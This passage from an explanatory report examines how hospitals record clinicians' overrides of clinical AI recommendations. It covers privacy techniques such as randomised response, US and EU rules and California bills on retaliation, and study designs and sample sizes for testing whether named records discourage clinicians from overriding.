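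Pseudonyms can still allow overrides to be weighted by clinicians' skill, at least for common conditions. But the custodian then holds a competence score for every clinician, which may be more damaging in a lawsuit than any single override. Pseudonyms also don't stop the scores from rewarding clinicians who accept every AI recommendation.

### Randomised response

A hospital can also avoid storing the true response. In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people embarrassing questions. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It lands on one of two opposite statements, such as "I have done this" and "I have not done this", and the respondent says whether that statement is true. The interviewer hears the answer but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

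Software could do something similar with overrides. It saves the true response with a probability of 0.75 and the opposite response with a probability of 0.25. If clinicians really override 720 of 10,000 recommendations, or 7.2%, the average result is:

| | Recorded as override | Recorded as acceptance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True overrides | 540 | 180 | 720 |
| True acceptances | 2,320 | 6,960 | 9,280 |
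| **Total** | **2,860** | **7,140** | **10,000** |

The log shows an override rate of 28.6%, but the hospital can recover the true rate because it knows how often the software reverses a response. If *t* is the true rate and *r* is the recorded one, then:

*r* = 0.75*t* + 0.25(1 − *t*) = 0.25 + 0.5*t*

*t* = (*r* − 0.25) / 0.5

With *r* at 28.6%, *t* is 7.2%. A manager who finds one entry marked "override" learns little from it, because only 540 of the 2,860 such entries, or 19%, record real overrides.

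The price is precision. With 10,000 accurate records, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points. After randomisation it is about 1.8 points, so the hospital would need roughly 12 times as many records to get the original precision back. It can choose a different balance:

| Probability of saving the true response | Recorded overrides that are real | Margin with 10,000 records |
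|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 41% | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 19% | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 10% | 4.8 points |

Randomisation hides a single decision much better than it hides a clinician's overall override rate. If the log keeps clinicians' names, a manager can apply the same correction to one person's records. With 500 records, which a busy clinician could produce in a week, the margin of error around a true rate of 7.2% is about 8 percentage points, so a clinician who overrides 30% of recommendations would stand out. The software must also randomise each response only once and save the result, because a manager who could request new randomised versions could average them to find the true response.

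The method produces poor training data. A developer who treated the 2,860 recorded overrides as corrections would be wrong about 81% of them. A developer who knows the reversal rate can adjust for it statistically over many cases, but each record still contributes much less information. The developer also needs to know what the clinician did instead, which can reveal whether the record was reversed. For example, an entry marked "accepted" beside a referral to cardiology is obviously a reversed override.

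The patient's chart creates the same difficulty, because it shows whether the patient received the recommended drug. Randomised response is therefore more useful for questions whose answers aren't in the chart, such as "Did you accept this recommendation despite thinking it was wrong?" The hospital could estimate how common such acceptances are without learning who made them. Clinicians who don't trust the software could toss two coins and reverse their answer only if both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

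### Rules that require records

American certification rules encourage software companies to build feedback records that identify the user. The version that took effect in 2025 requires certified health record systems to let clinicians give feedback on ordinary rule-based recommendations and to be able to export that feedback. Each exported entry includes at least the recommendation, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. The requirement does not cover predictive AI models, although a company may well use the same software for both.

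The rule concerns what the software can do and doesn't require a hospital to send clinicians' names to the developer, so the hospital could probably make the custodian the only recipient of the export. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing many certification requirements, including some about describing AI models, so a hospital should check the current rule before designing a system around the 2025 version.

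The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. The people overseeing such a system must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The Act doesn't generally require the log to name the person who overrode the system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watchlist, where the log must identify the people who checked the match. A European hospital could therefore probably log overrides under pseudonyms, as long as it kept the logs long enough. Under EU data protection law, a pseudonymous record would still be personal data for a custodian that could look up the name.

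These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### A federal bill about override data

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, could limit what hospitals do with named records if it becomes law. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on October 9, 2025, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

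The bill defines override data as "any data related to adherence to or deviation from" the output of a clinical AI or rule-based system. This includes acceptances and audit trails, so a hospital could not avoid the rules by ranking clinicians on agreement instead of overrides. Each hospital would need a policy against sharing override data about a particular clinician, or about a group if someone could reasonably infer who its members were. That test would cover the subtraction problem, which a minimum group size of ten clinicians would not.

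The bill does not define "sharing", however, so it is unclear whether a supervisor who opened the hospital's own log would break the rule. The bill also has no exception for a custodian, so a hospital might violate it by sending named records to an outside body for protection. The hospital could replace the names with pseudonyms before sending the records, but it would then hold the key linking the pseudonyms to the names.

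The ban on sharing has two exceptions. A hospital could tell patients or their representatives about decisions in the patient's care, and it could share the data in legal proceedings about malpractice, negligence or any violation of law. The bill also states that clinicians could still face malpractice claims over their overrides, so it would do little for clinicians who worry more about being sued than about how their managers will react.

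The bill's protection against employers is much stronger. If a clinician judged an override appropriate for the patient and acted within their scope of practice, the employer could not fire them, give them a bad appraisal or a worse schedule, or deny them a promotion for it. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for repeated ones, and clinicians could sue. The bill also protects staff who decide what a health plan will cover, so it could have helped at least some of the people working under NaviHealth's length-of-stay target.

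Hospitals would also have to set up a committee on clinical AI with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives where staff have a union. The committee would meet at least every three months. It would be well suited to approving minimum group sizes and deletion dates, although the bill doesn't give it that task.

### California's signed law and vetoed bill

California considered a narrower protection in 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, a clinical AI's output. Protecting both has an advantage over the federal bill, which bans retaliation only for overrides. If colleagues look down on people who agree with a computer, protecting only overrides could encourage unnecessary ones.

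The word "solely" would have limited the protection, because an employer like NaviHealth could have cited the fired therapist's missed paperwork deadlines as another reason. The bill also did not limit who could see override records, so clinicians would have had to rely on the ban on retaliation.

AB 2575 would also have stopped the companies and hospitals behind the AI from arguing, when sued, that a clinician's failure to override bad advice was a *superseding cause*, a later event that ends their responsibility. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame. The restriction might have reduced the pressure on clinicians to override just to protect themselves.

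Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he objected to making the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workers' complaints, decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. His message did not discuss the provision on lawsuits.

The bill was meant to avoid this problem by having the Labor Commissioner decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital disciplined a nurse after an override and cited poor care, the commissioner would find it hard to judge whether that was the real reason without forming some view of the care. The governor's objection therefore has merit, although the state could have addressed it by having a clinical panel advise the commissioner.

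A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and others objected more broadly in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). It argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review, and that hospitals would risk liability if they used peer review or discipline to correct a clinician's error.

This overstated the effect of the final text, which left workers' duty to meet the standard of care intact and let employers give other reasons for discipline. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) had pointed out in May that the bill preserved this duty. The coalition wrote its letter on August 18, before the last three amendments, and also objected to disclosure requirements that were in the April version (California State Assembly, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026) but not the final one. After the veto, the California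 Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Under the final text, a hospital could have taken action against a worker over the quality of care, but would have had to defend its reasons if the worker complained.

Supporters argued for protection mainly on grounds of patient safety. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding of the California Nurses Association said nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. The union also wanted to stop companies from blaming health workers for harm caused by the companies' AI. It gave no figures on retaliation or on how many more errors nurses would catch with legal protection.

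Newsom did sign AB 1979 on the same day. The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can use their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to independently perform any clinical work that legally requires a licence. The California Hospital Association became neutral on the bill after amendments, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*.

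| | S. 2997 | AB 2575 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced October 9, 2025 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| Limits sharing of override records | Yes | No | No |
| Bans retaliation for overriding | Yes | Yes, if it is the only reason | No |
| Bans retaliation for accepting | No | Yes, if it is the only reason | No |
| Main enforcers | Federal health and labour departments, states and private lawsuits | Labor Commissioner | Professional licensing boards |

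A nurse might argue that a hospital that punishes overrides has not taken reasonable steps to preserve her judgement under AB 1979, but the law gives her no specific procedure for complaining about retaliation. Another law signed the same day, described in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), may help a little because it bans relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. A hospital could not let software alone fire a nurse for a low agreement score, but a manager could still review the score and fire her.

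### Whether protection hides bad decisions

The hospitals' letter exaggerated the bill's effects, but their underlying worry remains. Some clinicians override good advice because they are careless or out of date, and protected data could make them harder to find. Suppose 49 clinicians override 5% of correct recommendations and one overrides 40%. If all 50 receive the same number of correct recommendations, the group's rate is only 5.7%, so a group report would not reveal the one clinician.

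Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations, and argues that each must be accountable for its part. On that view, a clinician remains responsible for the patient's care, but the developer should not be able to use the clinician's override record to excuse faulty software.

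Hospitals can hold clinicians accountable without ranking them by their overrides. Complaints, patients' outcomes and routine chart reviews can reveal poor care, whether or not an AI was involved. Reviewers can judge the treatment without knowing what the AI recommended, so they don't mistake disagreement with the AI for incompetence. Hospitals would still miss some dangerous clinicians this way, especially where harm is rare or takes years to appear.

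The custodian could report clinicians whose overrides repeatedly seem to harm patients. But most clinicians are not dangerous, so even a good test would flag many of the wrong people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clinicians often make dangerous overrides. A test that identifies 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 58 people, about 50 of them by mistake. Giving managers all 58 names would damage trust for little reason. An independent reviewer could check the charts first and pass on only the cases where the care itself was unacceptable. Clinicians should know about this exception before anyone collects their data, because if they discovered it later, they would find the other promises harder to believe.

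Even with such an exception, protection may allow more mistaken overrides. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that exposing names lowers the detection rate from 60% to 45% and the false-override rate from 5% to 3%, as in the earlier example of experts who became quieter. For 1,000 recommendations, the effects would be:

| Wrong recommendations | Extra missed errors | Mistaken overrides avoided | Exposure does more harm if a missed error is worse than a mistaken override by a factor above |
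|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 45 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3 | about 20 | 6.5 |

If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, protecting clinicians is clearly better unless mistaken overrides are much more harmful than missed errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, protection is better for patients only if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a mistaken override. That could be true of a missed cancer but probably not of a slightly unsuitable dose.

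These figures don't include the value of overrides for improving the AI. With exposure, the developer would also lose a quarter of the justified corrections at every error rate, because the experts would catch 45% of the errors instead of 60%. A hospital may also be able to reduce mistaken overrides without exposing anyone. For example, if the custodian's group reports show that clinicians often reject correct kidney warnings, the hospital can train everyone who prescribes the drugs.

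## How to test whether collection has changed behaviour

Hiding clinicians' names is worthwhile only if exposing them makes clinicians less willing to override. To find out whether it does, a hospital needs to measure how readily experts object and compare them with similar experts whose overrides nobody records by name. Comparing its override rate before and after it starts recording isn't enough, because overrides can fall from 105 per 1,000 recommendations to 72, as in the earlier example, either because the AI improved or because experts became less willing to object. Auditing accepted recommendations would show whether the detection rate had fallen, but not why, since the hospital may have updated the AI or retrained its staff in the same month.

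### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which the study of baseball umpires used, provides the measure. It assumes that every recommendation leaves the expert with some doubt, and that wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average than correct ones. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the level of doubt above which the expert overrides.

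Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas, which for overrides become:

*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

*c* = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-override rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.253 for 60% and −1.645 for 5%. For the baseline and the quieter experts, the results are:

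| | Detection rate | False-override rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Quieter experts | 45% | 3% | 1.76 | 1.00 |

The higher criterion accounts for most of the fall in the detection rate. By itself, it would have lowered the rate from 60% to 48%, whereas the drop in sensitivity alone would have lowered it only to 57%.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in behaviour. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw them needed less evidence to say "yes" than people without AI, but neither their sensitivity nor their overall accuracy differed significantly.

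The criterion in that experiment concerns saying "yes" rather than overriding, so its values can't be compared with those in the table. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a third definition, in which a positive value means a tendency to reject advice, whereas here it means a tendency to accept it.

An expert who has seen only four wrong recommendations may have caught all of them, and z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The paper also advises estimating sensitivity across several tests.

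A higher criterion isn't necessarily worse. The same paper gives a formula for the best criterion, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm it does to override a correct recommendation or accept a wrong one. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, experts should override only when the evidence they see would be at least nine times as likely if the recommendation were wrong as if it were correct. If 2% are wrong, the evidence should be at least 49 times as likely. Experts should therefore become more reluctant to override as the AI improves.

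People behave roughly this way when they search for rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as finding weapons in X-rayed baggage. When targets were rarer, people needed much more evidence to report one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smaller studies found larger effects, so the average may be too high. Still, if a hospital improved its AI and began recording names in the same month, the criterion could rise because AI errors had become rarer, even if nobody minded being recorded.

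Being watched can also lower the criterion. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), students looked for tools among other objects in images, with and without being filmed. When only 2% of the images contained a tool, the students missed 33.4% of the tools when unobserved and 30.7% when filmed. Across all conditions, filming lowered the criterion slightly and did not significantly change sensitivity. The students probably thought that missing a tool would look worse than a false alarm. The study did not involve AI, but recording could also lower clinicians' threshold for overriding, as it did for Almog's freelancers.

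### Introducing named records in random order

The most direct test is to start recording names at different sites at different times, in random order. A group of 12 clinics could start with three in January and add three more every three months. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes this kind of trial, in which every site eventually receives the change.

In February, the group would compare the three clinics where collection had started with the nine where it had not. All 12 would have the same version of the AI and the same winter illnesses, so neither could explain a difference between the two sets of clinics. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes this from comparing each clinic with its own past, where anything else that had changed could also explain a difference.

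The nine waiting clinics must also supply data, so the software would store responses without names at every clinic. The trial would vary only whether the software added names and who could see them. Clinicians would have to know which arrangement applied to them, since they can't react to recording they don't know about.

It is better to randomise clinics than individual decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who pays more attention to an algorithm's advice when more of her cases come with it, so giving her advice in some cases changes how she uses it in others. Similarly, a clinician who knew that the hospital recorded half of her overrides by name might become cautious about all of them. Clinicians who work at two clinics could still carry the effect from one to the other.

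This kind of trial takes longer than one in which half the sites start at once and requires repeated measurement, as *The effect of work-based mentoring on patient outcome in musculoskeletal physiotherapy* acknowledges. It also gives every site the change before anyone knows whether it works. Researchers usually accept this because they expect the change to do more good than harm, but here they suspect it does harm. A hospital group that has already decided to record names everywhere loses nothing by choosing the order at random. An undecided group should leave half its clinics without named records and stop the trial if the clinics with named records begin to miss many more errors.

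Two searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards and one of PubMed found no trial that randomised the logging of overrides. The searches could have missed published trials and would not have found a hospital's internal evaluation. Almog's experiment is the closest, but it randomised who could see the freelancers' responses, not whether the software stored them.

### Recording the expert's judgement first

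If clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a hospital can count the disagreements that never become overrides. Here is how that could separate better AI from quieter experts, with made-up numbers for 1,000 recommendations:

| | Disagreed at first | Overrode | Gave way | Disagreements that became overrides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 200 | 105 | 95 | 53% |
| Better AI | 140 | 72 | 68 | 51% |
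| Quieter experts | 200 | 72 | 128 | 36% |

When the AI improves, clinicians initially disagree with it less often. If they have instead become more reluctant to override it, they initially disagree as often as before but accept its recommendation more often. A more persuasive AI would also produce this second pattern, so the hospital still needs to compare these results with those from clinics that don't keep named records.

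Almog used this method with his freelancers. They kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements with the AI when the evaluator could not see their switches, and in 44% when the evaluator could see them. He then reversed a random 14% of the switches in the unobserved workers' results. This reduced their accuracy gain from the AI's advice from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the observed workers' gain of 20.3. The observed workers' extra overrides were therefore no better chosen than random ones.

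Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. An expert's estimate might change over two weeks without any AI, so the AI may not have caused every reversal.

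The main difficulty is that committing to a first judgement may change the final one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) explains that firmly committing to a belief makes it psychologically harder to give up. It cites an experiment in which mental health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing an AI's recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. A clinician who has just written "refer to cardiology" may therefore defend the referral more stubbornly than one who was only leaning towards it.

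*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites earlier research which found that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce overreliance on it, although people prefer systems that don't require this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same step for accountants but leaves open whether it would prevent harmful reliance or reinforce their initial mistakes.

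Requiring everyone to make a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation might also make care slightly worse. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians consulted an AI either before or after working through a case themselves. Their overall scores were similar, 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second, but the clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

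Recording a first judgement also makes it easier to see when someone switches to the AI's answer. Almog chose this design partly to show workers that he was reliably tracking when they adopted the AI's advice. A clinician who worries about looking indecisive might record the answer she expects from the AI as her first judgement, which would hide the disagreement.

A hospital can limit these problems by asking for first judgements in a small random sample of cases and not showing those judgements to managers. It should ask in the same way at clinics with and without named records. Commitment to a first judgement would then affect both groups, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of recording.

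### Inserting known errors

In a simulation, researchers can plant the same errors in the recommendations every clinician sees, then randomly vary who the clinicians think will see their answers. Because the researchers planted the errors, they already know which recommendations are wrong, which someone would have to work out in ordinary practice.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came close to testing chilling in this way. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The AI was fake and gave wrong results for 12 patients. In one session the researchers told the radiologists that they would save the AI's results, and in another that they would delete them. These are the radiologists' error rates for the 12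 patients:

| | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed cancers when the AI wrongly said "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unnecessary scans when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The radiologists followed the AI's wrong results more often when they believed any disagreement would be on record. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems safer when its result is on file and a lawyer might later find it.

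This is the best direct evidence of chilling among clinicians, but it is weak. Only the difference in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Five radiologists each read eight X-rays that didn't call for a scan, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them. Real consequences might make the effect larger.

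The experiment depended on deception, which an ethics board had approved and the researchers explained to the radiologists afterwards. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who suspected that the study was about his or her own behaviour and had not noticed the difference between saving and deleting. Clinicians who have been through one such study will be harder to deceive in the next. A hospital could avoid deception by telling everyone in advance that some of the advice will be wrong and actually showing a supervisor the results from one randomly chosen group.

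Simulations can also separate noticing an error from acting on it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then with an AI. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The experts rated their agreement with each AI score and could separately revise their own. They could tell the wrong scores from correct ones fairly well, on average giving a wrong score a lower agreement rating than a correct one about 77% of the time. If clinicians whose names were on record still reported low agreement with wrong advice but followed it more often, that would be strong evidence of chilling.

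Choosing how many errors to insert is difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI that was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use, and people may treat its advice differently from that of an AI that rarely fails.

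Frequent errors also make people more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that students searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers added displays known to contain it and told the students the answer afterwards. Clinicians could therefore detect a larger share of errors in a simulation full of them than in daily work. Giving both groups the same errors keeps the comparison fair, although collection might discourage overrides less when clinicians are unusually alert.

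Airport security software inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags and tells officers immediately if they have spotted a fake. Becker and colleagues note that officers whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. This shows how easily a test of detection can become another way to monitor staff. A hospital shouldn't insert wrong treatment advice in the same way, because a clinician might act on it before anyone could intervene.

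### Asking in confidence

A hospital can also compare the official record with what clinicians say privately. An independent researcher could choose 300 accepted recommendations at random from clinics with named records and 300 from clinics without them, and ask the clinicians, "Did you think this advice was probably wrong when you followed it?" If they said yes in 30 cases from the first group and 15 from the second, named records would appear to have doubled how often clinicians followed advice they thought was probably wrong.

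Asking clinicians whether they gave a patient treatment they doubted is cheap and needs no change to the software, but it relies on honest answers. Ling and colleagues (2025), cited by Almog, found that people under-report their use of AI even in a university survey, where little is at stake. Clinicians may be even less willing to admit that they acted against their own judgement. Randomised response would help, but it needs a much larger sample. The researcher should ask before the outcome is known, because a bad result can make people remember doubts they never had.

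Confidentiality creates an ethical problem when the patient is still in danger. If a nurse says privately that a patient is getting the wrong dose, the researcher would need a way to warn the people treating the patient without naming the nurse. The researcher should explain this to the nurse before asking any questions. Asking only about completed treatment is simpler, but the nurse's memory will be less reliable.

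### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two groups of equal size, the number of wrong recommendations needed in each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen risks of error. With 0.60 and 0.45, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170.

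This calculation treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the result by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each clinician sees and ρ measures how similar one clinician's decisions are. If *m* is 20 and ρ is 0.05, which is only an assumption, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 330 wrong recommendations. The total number of recommendations depends on how often the AI is wrong:

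| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Total per group if decisions are independent | Total per group with similar decisions by each clinician |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 570 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| 2% | 8,500 | 16,600 |

Reviewers have to judge these recommendations to find the wrong ones. At five minutes per review, two groups of 3,300 would take 550 hours, and two groups of 16,600 almost 2,800. Comparing override rates would be a misleading substitute, though a tempting one because it needs no reviewers and only about 1,200 independent recommendations per group to detect a fall from 10.5% to 7.2%.

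A trial that randomises whole clinics needs more data, because *m* is then the number of wrong recommendations at each clinic. With 100 per clinic and the same ρ, the multiplier is almost 6, so each group would need about 1,000 wrong recommendations from 10 or 11 clinics. A staggered trial needs its own calculation because each clinic spends time in both groups. Several hospitals would probably have to run such a trial together.

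A simulation is more manageable. With 20 planted errors per clinician, 17 clinicians in each group would be enough. If only 10% of the advice were wrong, as it might be in practice, each clinician would have to work through 200 cases. Making 30% of it wrong would cut that to 67, but the simulation would then test how clinicians respond to an AI they would soon learn to distrust.
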